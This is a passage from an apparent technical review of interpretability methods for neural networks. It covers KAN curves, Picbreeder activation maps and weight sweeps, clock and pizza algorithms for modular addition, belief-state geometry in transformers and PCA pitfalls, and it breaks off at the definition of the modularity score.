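After pruning, the networks for simple formulas have few enough curves for a person to inspect them all. In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, Alves and Vicente (2026) used KAN layers in a six-layer language model with about 10 million parameters and analysed all 884,736 curves by computer.

For the 50 most active curves in each layer, they tested whether any of six simple functions, such as a cubic or an S-shaped curve, fit with an R² above 0.99. They also measured how much of the variation among all the curves in a layer could come from mixing four shared shapes. They then repeated the analysis on models with larger grid sizes, which allow more detailed curves.

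| Grid size | Error on held-out text | Active curves that fit a simple function | Variation captured by four shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.288 | 97% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.312 | 18.7% | 91% |
| 10 | 0.371 | 13.3% | 75% |

Poor training doesn't explain the decline in simple fits, because the models had comparable errors. Most of the decline came between grid sizes 2 and 5, where the error changed little.

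At grid size 2, every curve in the model is a mixture of the same six functions. Four shapes therefore capture almost all the variation regardless of what the model has learned, and they also captured 99.9% of it in an untrained model. Training did contribute to the simple fits, since only about 63% of the most active curves in an untrained model passed. Alves and Vicente found almost the same pattern at this grid size in models trained on a different collection of text.

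Keeping the grid small does not always solve the problem, though. In Liu and colleagues' formula experiments, networks with very coarse curves tended to combine several curves to represent a single function, which made the plot harder to interpret.

The curves in the language model helped the researchers find parts they could remove. Removing the least active 20–25% raised the error by less than 0.005, while removing a random 10% did more damage than removing the least active 30%. But the researchers could also prune similar amounts of an ordinary network with little damage when they ranked its neurons by activation.

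For a small formula, a researcher can replace every curve with a known function, refit the constants and check whether the error disappears. No comparable test exists for the language model, because nobody knows the formula it should contain. Alves and Vicente therefore treat their simple fits as evidence that the curves are smooth, not as evidence of symbolic laws. Each curve shows how one activation contributes to the next sum, but what that activation represents depends on all the curves before it. Faroughi and colleagues note that a deep KAN written out as a formula can be as opaque as an ordinary network, even when each function is simple.

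## What do images of every neuron's activity show?

When a network's input is two-dimensional, an activation map shows what a neuron responds to more directly than a KAN's curves do. Each point in the map represents one possible input, and its colour shows the neuron's activation for that input. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) drew these maps for pairs of networks with almost identical outputs and found that the maps looked completely different.

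### Networks that draw a single picture

Each network studied turns a pixel's position into its colour. The inputs are the coordinates x and y, both between −1 and 1, a scaled distance from the centre, 1.4√(x² + y²), and a constant. The outputs are hue, saturation and brightness. Running a network once for every pixel of a 256 × 256 grid gives the only picture it can produce. That picture therefore shows the network's output for all 65,536 inputs, whereas one picture from an image generator is only a sample of its behaviour.

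The same runs give an activation map for every hidden neuron. The neurons use several nonlinear functions, including sines and bell curves. For example, a neuron that computes 2e^(−x²) − 1 has an activation of 0.56 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, so its map is a vertical band symmetric about x = 0.

Such a map shows almost all of a neuron's behaviour. It doesn't cover positions outside the square, and it could miss patterns finer than the pixels (a sine neuron that completed exactly one cycle between neighbouring pixels would look flat). Like a probe, it also doesn't show whether later layers use the neuron.

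### An evolved skull and its trained copy

One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more, and a program mutated and combined the networks that generated them to make the next 15. The networks started small, and mutations changed their weights and sometimes added neurons or connections. The site set no target. Users could publish a picture for others to continue from, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

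The evolved skull network had irregular wiring, with some connections skipping several layers. Kumar and colleagues converted it into an ordinary layered network that does exactly the same computation. For example, where a neuron in layer 2 fed one in layer 7, they added neurons in layers 3 to 6 that pass the value along unchanged. Many maps in the converted network are therefore repeats, and only 24 are distinct.

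They then gave the same layered architecture random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, using every pixel at each of 100,000 steps. The result looks the same as the original. The architecture could also have held the evolved solution, so the difference between the networks comes from how the search set the weights. (Gradient descent on the original irregular wiring got stuck with all three seeds, which is why the conversion was necessary.)

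The evolved network's maps are left–right symmetric from the early layers onward, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained copy's maps show fine, irregular patterns, and the two sides don't match until the output. Kumar and colleagues found similar contrasts for a butterfly and an apple. The evolved apple network computes the stem and the body separately and then combines them, while its copy mixes them throughout.

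Kumar and colleagues call the copies' organisation a fractured entangled representation. A representation is fractured if the network splits the information behind a single concept into disconnected pieces, such as separate computations for the two halves of a face, and entangled if behaviours that should be independent affect each other. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which has one unbroken function for each key capability and keeps independent capabilities apart. Kumar and colleagues treat this as an ideal that real networks may only approach.

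They also make weight sweeps, in which they vary one weight gradually, keep the rest fixed, and redraw the output at each step. In the evolved skull network, one weight controls the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the evolved apple network, one weight swings the stem from side to side. Sweeps in the trained copies mostly smear or break up the picture. Even a weight that changes the size of the apple also changes the stem.

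From these examples, Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured entangled representations, possibly including in large language models. They cite GPT-3, a 2020 language model, which correctly added pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but got the same sum wrong three times with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but they acknowledge that it may have learned either one general way of adding or just separate methods that cover more cases.

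### What the symmetry shows

The symmetry in the sweeps mostly follows from the symmetry in the maps, so the sweeps provide little independent confirmation of it. These networks process each pixel separately. If every neuron in some layer has the same activation at (x, y) as at (−x, y), the later layers receive identical values for the two pixels. The output is then symmetric whatever the later weights are, so sweeping a later weight cannot break the symmetry. This holds only approximately for the skull, which is slightly lopsided, but it explains why the two sides still match in most sweeps of the evolved network.

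Symmetry is also fairly easy for these networks to achieve, because two of the inputs, y and the distance from the centre, are already the same on both sides. A network that gave x no weight would produce a perfectly symmetric picture, and it could in principle produce any symmetric picture, because y and the distance together determine x². The trained copy has the same inputs but no symmetric maps, so it handles the two sides differently for most of the computation.

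But a symmetric map can combine parts that should be separate. Suppose a neuron responds to both eyes and to the edges of the jaw. Its map would be symmetric, but changing the neuron's outgoing weight would alter the eyes and the jaw together. In Kumar and colleagues' terms, symmetric maps are evidence that a representation is unified, but little evidence about whether it is factored. Sweeps that change only the mouth or only the apple's stem are better evidence of separate parts.

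A skull also has no formula to compare a network against. The evolved network does provide the function graph that generated the training data, so a researcher can check whether the copy recovered that graph. The maps indicate that it didn't, but the copy could still use another decomposition that people wouldn't recognise as eyes and a mouth.

### Looking along other directions

A layer whose neurons look disorganised might look organised in another basis. Kumar and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because the copy's maps contain so many fine patterns unrelated to the skull. They also tested for this in two ways.

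They first redrew the copy's maps using principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most, each at right angles to the others. The new maps looked slightly better organised but far less clean than the evolved network's. But principal components are only one choice of basis, and the directions with the most variation may not correspond to meaningful parts.

The second test didn't rely on finding the right basis. It shifted a whole column of weights, chosen at random from a random layer, in a random direction, which is equivalent to sweeping a single weight after randomly rotating the layer's activations. The evolved network still produced recognisable, symmetric variations, and the copy still produced distortions.

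This reply is strong for symmetry. Any mixture of symmetric maps is symmetric, so a layer with only symmetric maps in one basis has only symmetric maps in every basis. No rotation can make the copy's layers fully symmetric, although one might concentrate the asymmetry in fewer directions. The asymmetry could also be measured without choosing a basis, by subtracting each map's mirror image from it, halving the result, and summing the squares over all pixels and neurons in the layer. This sum, as a share of the layer's total squared activation, is the same after any rotation.

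Random sweeps are a much weaker test for separate parts. If a layer had one direction for the eyes and another for the mouth, a random direction would almost certainly mix both with everything else, and sweeping it would change several things at once. The failure of random sweeps therefore doesn't rule out a particular set of directions that each represent one part. Geiger and colleagues found the missing roles in their matching task by searching for a suitable rotation. A comparable search for the skull would have to start from a hypothesis about what its parts are.

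Kumar and colleagues also trained ordinary ReLU networks on the same pictures to test whether the unusual mix of nonlinear functions caused the fracture. In the ReLU skull network, many maps show a visible skull overlaid with erratic fine patterns, which cancel out by the final layer. They count this as fracture too. However, some untidiness is natural with ReLU. For example, the symmetric function |x| can be built by adding ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), whose maps are each blank on one side.

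### The choice of examples

A few attractive sweeps prove little if someone picked them from thousands. Kumar and colleagues say they chose sweeps that show both networks at their best but are broadly representative of the majority. They also published every sweep for the skull, the butterfly and the apple, so others can check. Their argument still relies on looking at the pictures, because they don't count how many sweeps in each network leave a coherent object.

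Selection within Picbreeder is harder to deal with. Every new picture came from mutated networks, so a network whose pictures lost their structure after small weight changes gave users nothing worth choosing. A network that produced a wider mouth or a tilted stem instead could be chosen and mutated again. Users therefore unknowingly selected for orderly responses to weight changes, which are what a sweep measures. The loss used in gradient descent did not reward such responses, because it depended only on the picture the network produced with its current weights.

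Kumar and colleagues think this history is part of the explanation. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between steps 20 and 36, long before any picture looked like a skull, and later pictures inherited it. They also cite a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley, in which an evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets, without people guiding the selection. The resulting networks had noticeably more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that the difference comes more from having a fixed target than from gradient descent itself.

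The comparison shows that two networks can draw the same picture in very different ways. It is less informative about how often trained networks miss a decomposition, because the targets are notable pictures that evolved networks had already drawn. This choice of targets guarantees that each has at least one compact solution with orderly responses to weight changes, which may not be true of an arbitrary picture.

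### A model as the judge

Do and colleagues, who found that retraining evolved wiring only partly restored its original organisation, wanted to replace visual impressions with a number. They change one nonzero weight at a time, adding 0.5 for the Picbreeder pictures, and ask a vision-language model (a model that answers questions about images) about the result. Their compositional score is the fraction of these weights for which the picture still shows the same object after the change. If it does for 60 of 100 nonzero weights, the score is 0.6.

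They used the score to test a method called similarity-based pruning. The method compares the activation maps within each layer, and when two are similar enough, it removes one of the two neurons at random. The network then trains further and the process repeats. The similarity threshold is 1 divided by the number of active neurons in the layer. In a layer with 20 active neurons, the threshold is 0.05, on a scale where unrelated maps score 0 and identical ones score 1, so the method also removes neurons whose maps are only slightly similar.

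Pruning reduced the skull network from 5,477 weights to 343, about 6%. The surviving maps were more symmetric and had clearer shapes. A picture with fewer neurons tends to look tidier anyway, so the comparison with other pruning methods matters. Do and colleagues pruned to similar sizes with three standard methods (Lottery Ticket pruning, Wanda and LLM-Pruner), and the maps stayed disorganised. All three scored 0 on the skull, the butterfly and the apple.

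Networks pruned by similarity scored between 0.05 and 0.07 with the least effective training algorithm and between 0.18 and 0.28 with the most effective. The highest scores listed are 0.63 for the skull, 0.86 for the butterfly and 0.57 for the apple, probably for the original evolved networks. If so, more than a third of the evolved skull's weights fail the test, and pruning closes less than half of the gap to the evolved networks for any of the three pictures.

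Do and colleagues varied the number of layers by up to three in each direction and found that the score peaked at a particular depth for each picture. For the skull, the best depth was 12 layers, and the organised maps disappeared with 11 or 13. They suggest estimating the best depth from how poorly the picture compresses as a PNG file, since a more complicated picture may need more steps. They judge the estimate by whether it is within six layers of the best depth. Because the peak is so narrow, a researcher would still have to try many depths.

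A model has advantages over a person as a judge because it can cover every weight, which removes the temptation to display only the best sweeps, and it applies the same question each time. But the question that Do and colleagues chose measures robustness as much as composition. A weight with no visible effect passes, because the image still shows a skull. The score also depends on arbitrary scaling. Like ReLU neurons, the neurons that pass values along unchanged can be rescaled without altering the picture, but if the rescaling makes an outgoing weight ten times smaller, adding 0.5 to it has ten times the effect.

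The test's definition and its prompt also conflict. Under the definition, a "yes" from the model means that the object is still recognisable. The prompt asks whether the second picture shows a meaningful change, so a "yes" means nearly the opposite. The scores of 0 fit the definition better, since a weight change that wrecks the picture should get a "yes" to the prompt. But the prompt counts changes in shape or structure as meaningful, so if "no change" is a pass, a weight that neatly widens the mouth could fail while a weight that does nothing passes. Either way, a single yes-or-no answer can't separate an orderly change from a ruined picture, which was the reason for doing weight sweeps.

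The judge was Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a fairly small model. Do and colleagues accept that the judge is imperfect but defend its score because the rankings agree with their own reading of the activation maps. The score is therefore more a faster substitute for human inspection than an independent check on it. A stronger check would be to have the model score networks whose parts are already known.

One experiment did use known parts, though with a different measure. The input was three on/off switches, each of which added a striped pattern to an 8 × 8 image. A network counted as compositional if its first-layer neurons each correlated mainly with one switch. Over ten runs for each network size, the proportion of compositional networks was highest at a width of six neurons and fell as the layers became wider. The switches are separate inputs, so the network only has to keep them apart, which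 is much easier than discovering the parts of a skull from pixel positions.

Their theoretical account of the best size is harder to accept. Under this account, nearly every successful run at that size must end in a compositional network, but the proportion they calculate for three parts is only 0.26%.

Do and colleagues trained one network to draw the skull, the butterfly and the apple, with an extra input to select the picture. Pruning the network produced no compositional structure. Kumar and colleagues had speculated that seeing many skulls might lead a network to discover that skulls are symmetric. This experiment doesn't test that idea properly because the three pictures are unrelated, but it shows that adding targets isn't enough by itself to produce compositional structure.

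Some properties of a map can be measured without a judge. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) mentions work by Xu (2026) that applies total variation to the activations of picture-drawing networks. Total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of values 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, and 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3. This gives an objective measure of the fine, irregular patterns in the trained copies. But it only measures smoothness, so a completely blank map would get the lowest value.

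### Training for regular maps

Sheppard and colleagues, who include two of Kumar's co-authors, tried to make gradient descent produce maps more like the evolved ones. They train a second network, which they call a unified factored organizer, alongside the main one. It is an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. The main network's loss becomes

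loss = picture error + λ × rebuilding error

where λ sets the strength of the pressure. A regular map is easier to rebuild from a few numbers than an irregular one, so the main network can lower its loss by making its maps more regular. Sheppard and colleagues first rescale every map to the same average and spread, which stops the main network from reducing the error just by shrinking its activations.

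In one version, the autoencoder compresses all 65,536 values in each neuron's map into two numbers, also using the neuron's layer and type. It trains only on the quarter of each map that it already reconstructs best. Otherwise it could learn to reconstruct the irregular parts too, which would weaken the pressure to remove them. A second version compresses a whole layer's activations at one pixel into four numbers.

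Both versions gave the butterfly network more symmetric maps with more recognisable features than ordinary training did. The results varied with the seed, and both networks that Sheppard and colleagues display drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. As with Brain-Inspired Modular Training, the training rewards the structure that viewers then see, so the results show only that gradient descent can reach more regular maps.

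Regular maps also did not always mean separate parts. The network trained with the first version had many redundant neurons with almost the same map, a natural result of requiring that two numbers be enough to describe every map. The evolved networks look quite different, with a handful of distinct maps that each contribute something.

To look for a benefit beyond appearance, Sheppard and colleagues trained a small transformer on half of the 9,312 possible problems in division modulo 97. Networks trained on such tasks often fit the training examples long before they can solve new ones, a delay known as grokking. With weight decay, a standard method for keeping weights small, the transformer took a median of 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on the other half. With the best autoencoder, it took 8,000, about 12 times faster.

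That version compressed attention weights rather than neurons' activation maps. A transformer computes these weights for each input, and they set how much one position in the text draws on another. The table gives the speed-ups over weight decay alone, based on eight runs per setting. The last column is for an untrained autoencoder with random weights.

| What the autoencoder compresses | Learned autoencoder | Fixed random autoencoder |
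|---|---|---|
| One neuron's activations across problems | 2.04× | 1.07× |
| One layer's activations on a single problem | 3.16× | 2.39× |
| One attention weight across problems | 12.25× | 1 of 8 runs reached 99% |
| One layer's attention weights on a single problem | 7.54× | 2.97× |

Compressing individual neurons' maps is the closest equivalent of the butterfly experiment. It only about doubled the training speed, and one of the eight runs did not reach 99% accuracy within the 150,000-step limit. The learned autoencoder beat the random one in every row, so learning a model of the activations helps. But training was faster with a random autoencoder on whole layers than with a learned one on single neurons' maps. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from restricting how activations can vary, whatever the restriction is.

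The speed-ups count only the transformer's training steps, not the autoencoder's extra computation. They are good evidence that pressure towards compressible activations can make a network generalise sooner on this task, but they don't show that the resulting maps divide the task into its true parts. Making maps compressible also doesn't reliably help. Without weight decay, the version that compresses neurons' maps reached 99% accuracy in only one of eight runs, even with a limit of 4 million steps, while all eight runs with no autoencoder reached it.

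## Can a plot of activations identify the algorithm a network uses?

Activation maps show one neuron at a time. To see a whole layer at once, researchers can plot each input as a point. If a layer has 128 neurons, each input produces 128 activations, which are the coordinates of a point in a 128-dimensional space. Inputs with similar activations lie close together.

Points in 128 dimensions can't be plotted directly, so researchers project them onto two or three. A common method, principal component analysis (PCA), plots the points along the first two or three principal components, the directions of greatest variance. If the first two account for 50% and 30% of the total variance, a plot of those two leaves out the remaining 20%. *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* (2022), which covers PCA in neuroscience, warns that the method captures all types of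 variance, including random variability.

### Numbers on a circle

When a network learns modular addition, a PCA plot of its embeddings often shows the numbers arranged in a circle, as in two branches of Liu and colleagues' three-branch network. The circle suggests that the network adds numbers by adding angles, as on a clock. Each hour on a 12-hour clock is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, a full turn plus 30°, which is the position of 1, the remainder when 13 is divided by 12.

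A network stores coordinates, not angles, but two identities let it add angles using coordinates alone:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

The number 10 has coordinates (0.5, −0.87) and 3 has (0, 1). Applying the trigonometric angle-addition identities to these coordinates gives (0.87, 0.5), the position of 1. The network can then score each possible answer by how well its position matches this point.

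Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, tested whether a network does this. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Its embeddings contained waves at only a few frequencies. At frequency k, the number t sits at an angle of k × t × 360°/113, so each frequency arranges the numbers around the circle in a different order.

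Several frequencies work better than one because, on any single circle, the right answer's neighbours score almost as high as the right answer. The network mainly used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the next number up would score about −2.

Nanda and colleagues made several checks beyond the periodic patterns. They found that the weights from the hidden neurons to the answers consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. The sine and cosine of the angle for a + b accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance in the activations along those directions. This is better evidence than the circle, which shows only how the network represents a and b separately.

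They then replaced 433 of the network's 512 hidden neurons with fitted wave formulas, which raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Keeping only the ten directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it from almost zero to 5.27, worse than random guessing. The embeddings also contained a sixth frequency that later layers hardly used, so someone looking only at a plot of the embeddings would overestimate how many circles mattered.

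PCA can also create wave patterns from data that contain none. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) reports that in these "phantom oscillations", each component usually has its own frequency and lower frequencies explain more variance. Nanda and colleagues' result doesn't fit that pattern, because a circle needs two components with the same frequency and the frequencies in their network were not the lowest available.

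### The clock and the pizza

Even when a network uses a circle in its activations, a plot of the circle doesn't show how the network uses it. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues describe two algorithms that start from the same circle. The clock algorithm adds angles, as above, which requires multiplying coordinates of a by coordinates of b. The pizza algorithm instead averages the points for a and b.

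On the 12-hour clock, 10 and 3 add up to 1, and the average of their positions is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15°. For 0 and 1, which also add up to 1, the average is (0.93, 0.25), again at 15°. For 5 and 8, which have the same sum, it is (−0.68, −0.18), on the same line but on the other side of the centre. The averages for all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, so the disc divides into pizza slices, with two opposite slices for each answer.

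The network then has to identify the line, whichever side the point is on. Absolute values make this possible, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. Doubling the angle turns both 15° and 195° into 30°, the position of 1. ReLU neurons can compute absolute values easily, but multiplication is harder for them.

The pizza algorithm cannot distinguish the answers for pairs of numbers that are opposite each other on the circle. The averages of 0 and 6, 1 and 7, and 2 and 8 are all at the centre, although the three answers differ. With an odd modulus no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the averages of nearly opposite pairs are still close to the centre and hard to tell apart. A network can compensate by using several circles, since pairs that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

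Zhong and colleagues trained two transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which can multiply quantities that depend on the two inputs, and the other had constant attention, which only adds them. The embeddings formed circles in both, but other measurements distinguished the two networks.

| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
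| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

Gradient symmetricity compares how an answer's score responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. The pizza algorithm averages the embeddings, so the responses should match, but in the clock algorithm they generally should not. Distance irrelevance is low when the right answer's score depends strongly on a − b. This dependence is expected in the pizza algorithm because the average of two points lies closer to the centre when the points are farther apart.

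The most revealing test kept a single circle and discarded the rest of the embedding. The constant-attention network's accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of a − b, as the pizza algorithm predicts, while the ordinary network's accuracy didn't depend on a − b. With one circle kept, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores, and the clock formula explained 75%. Someone who tested only the clock formula might have considered 75% a reasonable match.

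Networks that learn modular addition don't always arrange the numbers in a circle either. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of the task, but only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' successful one-layer transformers counted as circular, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Their criterion was strict, requiring the first four components to be almost pure waves, so some of the rest may have been partly circular. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

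### Two algorithms or one?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and pizza algorithms are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a group of numbers, and only one number is in both groups.

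A neuron can select such a group with a wave. If the modulus is 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers and is positive only for numbers that leave a remainder of 0, 1 or 5 when divided by 6. If the modulus is 67, the same frequency repeats about every 6.09 numbers, so the groups are only approximate. Neurons with different frequencies select different groups, and the right answer gets the highest total because it belongs to a selected group at every frequency. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

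McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in dense networks and transformers with one to four layers. When they replaced every hidden neuron in dense networks with fitted waves, the networks still got every test answer right. With modulus 66, networks of all types more often learned frequencies that give exact groups, as the comparison with the theorem would suggest.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the clock algorithm doesn't arise in practice. They downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' trained networks, one of each type, and applied PCA to the pre-ReLU values of first-layer neurons that shared a frequency. At this stage, the clock algorithm should produce a ring and the pizza algorithm a filled disc. Both networks produced a disc, and two components captured over 99% of the variance. Hundreds of newly trained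 networks, covering both types of attention, gave similar results.

This plot is more informative than the plot of embeddings because the two algorithms would produce different shapes at this point in the network. However, the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the networks' final scores remain. The dispute is partly about whether those differences are large enough to count the algorithms as separate.

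The answer depends on how specifically the decomposition is stated. "Combine several waves so that they agree only on the right answer" describes both networks. "Multiply the coordinates" and "average the points" are more specific, and a network could match the general description without matching a given specific one. McCracken and colleagues compare the general description to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. But we can predict less from the general description. For instance, we can't use it to predict that a network left with one circle will fail on nearly opposite numbers.

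The order of the numbers can also hide a shared algorithm. In modular multiplication, earlier researchers had found waves at all frequencies, with no simple pattern. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, attributes this to the choice of basis, not to a different algorithm. Modulo 7, every nonzero number is a power of 3: 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵ (after taking remainders). The product of 2 and 6 is therefore 3² × 3³ = 3⁵, or 5. Arranging the numbers by exponent turns multiplication into addition on a circle.

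In language models, a circle may be even less related to the algorithm the model uses. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that the language model Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. Earlier work had found that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which might suggest that they add angles instead. The 2026 paper also notes that little work has tested whether such shapes affect a model's output.

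### A shape predicted in advance

Researchers usually see the circle first and then look for an algorithm that would explain it. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues instead worked out a much more complicated shape before looking for it.

They trained transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states at random and output a symbol at each step. An observer sees only the symbols, so the best it can do is keep a probability for each hidden state. This set of probabilities is called a belief state. After each symbol, a state's new probability is proportional to the total probability of all the ways the process could have produced that symbol and ended in that state.

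One simple process outputs a 0, then a 1, then a random digit (0 or 1), and repeats. At first, an observer considers each of the three stages equally likely. Suppose the first symbol is a 1. It came either from the fixed 1 stage, which always produces a 1, or from the random stage, which produces a 1 half the time. The observer should believe with probability 2/3 that a random digit comes next and with probability 1/3 that the fixed 0 does. If the next symbol is another 1, it must be the random digit, so the observer now knows which stage the process is in.

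When a process has three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For a process called Mess3, the possible belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The transformer never saw the hidden states and learned only to predict the next symbol.

For each input, Shai and colleagues recorded 64 activations from the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer. They fitted a linear probe to predict the three probabilities from these activations, then plotted its predictions. The plot showed the fractal. The predictions had a mean squared error of about 0.0004, so they were typically off by about 0.02.

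Unlike PCA, this method selects the projection that best matches the expected picture, so it needs stronger controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone didn't produce it. It also appeared when the researchers fitted the probe on 20% of the data and plotted the other 80%. When they kept the same set of belief states but shuffled which input each one belonged to, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. This means the method couldn't produce a fractal from activations that didn't track the beliefs.

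These controls leave other explanations open. Beliefs depend heavily on recent symbols, so a simple record of those symbols might predict them fairly well. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) therefore runs the same kind of probe on the last one, two or four symbols, as well as on an untrained transformer. A fractal in the activations may also differ from the one the belief states form. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) applied PCA to transformers trained on Mess3 and found two fractals. The one in the final layer matched the belief states, but an earlier one, just after attention, had a markedly different structure.

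In Mess3, beliefs and next-symbol predictions also have similar geometry. To separate them, Shai and colleagues used a process that outputs two random bits and then a third bit indicating whether the first two differ. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the beliefs recovered from the transformer matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions. But this worked only when they combined the activations from all layers, so a plot of any single layer would have missed the structure.

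The experiments show that belief states are recoverable, but Shai and colleagues did not test whether the transformers use them to make predictions. They mention a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Training therefore tends to produce the geometry even though a correct solution does not require it.

### Separate factors in separate directions

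The same approach can test whether a network separates a process into parts. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five independent processes side by side, with beliefs about each one requiring two dimensions. They combined the five outputs into one of 432 symbols, so the data contained no labels for the parts.

With five processes that each have three hidden states, a network could track a probability for every combination of states, which would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or track each process separately, which would take 5 × 2 = 10. When the processes are independent, the separate probabilities contain the same information as the joint ones. For example, if one process is in state A with probability 0.2 and another is in state B with probability 0.5, the probability of both is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

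Linear probes recovered all five sets of beliefs, but they could have done so whether the network tracked the sets separately or jointly. The two arrangements differ in how many dimensions they would need: 10 for separate tracking and 135 for joint tracking. At the start of training, it took about 100 dimensions to capture 95% of the variance. After training it took 11, which is close to the number for separate tracking. The main network had only 120 dimensions, too few for joint tracking, but networks with up to 480 gave similar results.

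To see whether the parts were in separate directions, Shai and colleagues varied each process in turn while holding the other four fixed, and found the directions in which the activations changed. If the five sets of directions were completely separate, their dimensions would add up to the number needed for all of them together. The dimensions added up to 14, but all five sets together needed only 12, which indicates a small overlap.

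They also replaced some symbols with random ones, which makes beliefs about the five processes depend on one another, so tracking each process separately loses information. At every noise level, the networks' activations still shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With more noise, the activations later expanded to recover the lost information.

Shai and colleagues see these results as a reason for optimism about representations, in contrast to the fractured networks that Kumar and colleagues found. The two studies also differ in task and method. The five processes are statistically independent, unlike the parts of a skull, and Shai and colleagues looked for separate directions, which need not line up with individual neurons.

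### Simple features take up more of the plot

Counting the dimensions that capture 95% of the variance assumes that the remaining 5% matters little. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, show that this assumption can be wrong. They trained a dense network with 32 binary inputs to give two answers. The easy answer was the value of one input, and the hard answer was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1. The network learned to give both answers perfectly, including on examples it had not seen in training.

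A plot of the first two principal components of the last hidden layer showed two clear clusters, which matched the two values of the easy answer. The hard answer had no visible effect. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of these experiments, reports that the easy answer explained over 50% of the layer's variance and the hard answer about 5%. A reader of the plot could reasonably conclude that the network computed only the easy answer.

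The gap arises partly because networks learn easy features first. When the researchers taught the network the hard answer first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. The gap also arises because a hard feature can be computed in several ways. For example, "exactly one of X and Y is 1" can be computed as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X". A network may represent pieces of several such solutions, which spreads the variance over many directions. The gap disappeared when the network learned the hard answer first and the researchers also counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs.

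The same bias affects comparisons between networks. By a standard similarity measure, a network trained on both answers looked much like one trained only on the easy answer. More generally, *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* cites a proof that, in two-layer linear networks, neither the function a network computes nor its representational geometry determines the other.

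In the noisy version of Shai and colleagues' experiment, a network that seems to track five processes separately might already represent some of the connections between them in directions with little variance. The 95% threshold could miss these connections, even if they improved the network's predictions.

Giving every direction equal weight wouldn't solve the problem, because many directions contain only noise. In Lampinen and colleagues' network, at most two dimensions of the last hidden layer can affect the two answers. The hard answer appeared in later principal components, but the researchers knew what to look for. When a task's decomposition is known, a researcher can colour the points by each intermediate quantity and check the later components too. But these colourings don't cover quantities the network computes that aren't in the decomposition.

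## How often does a trained network's wiring match the known structure?

Each drawing or plot so far comes from at most a handful of networks. To find out how often wiring matches a function graph, researchers have to examine many networks, so they replace the viewer's impression of modules with a score that a program can calculate.

### Scoring modules

The most common score is modularity, or Q. Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, devised it for networks of all kinds, including friendships in a karate club. For a given division into modules,

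Q = Σᵢ (eᵢᵢ − aᵢ²)

Here eᵢᵢ is the share of connections inside module i, and aᵢ is the share of connection ends in that module. If connections were made without regard to the modules, the expected share inside module i would be aᵢ², so Q measures the excess over chance. Newman (2003), in *Fast algorithm for detecting community structure in networks*, notes that connections can also count in proportion to their strength, which for a neural network is the absolute weight.

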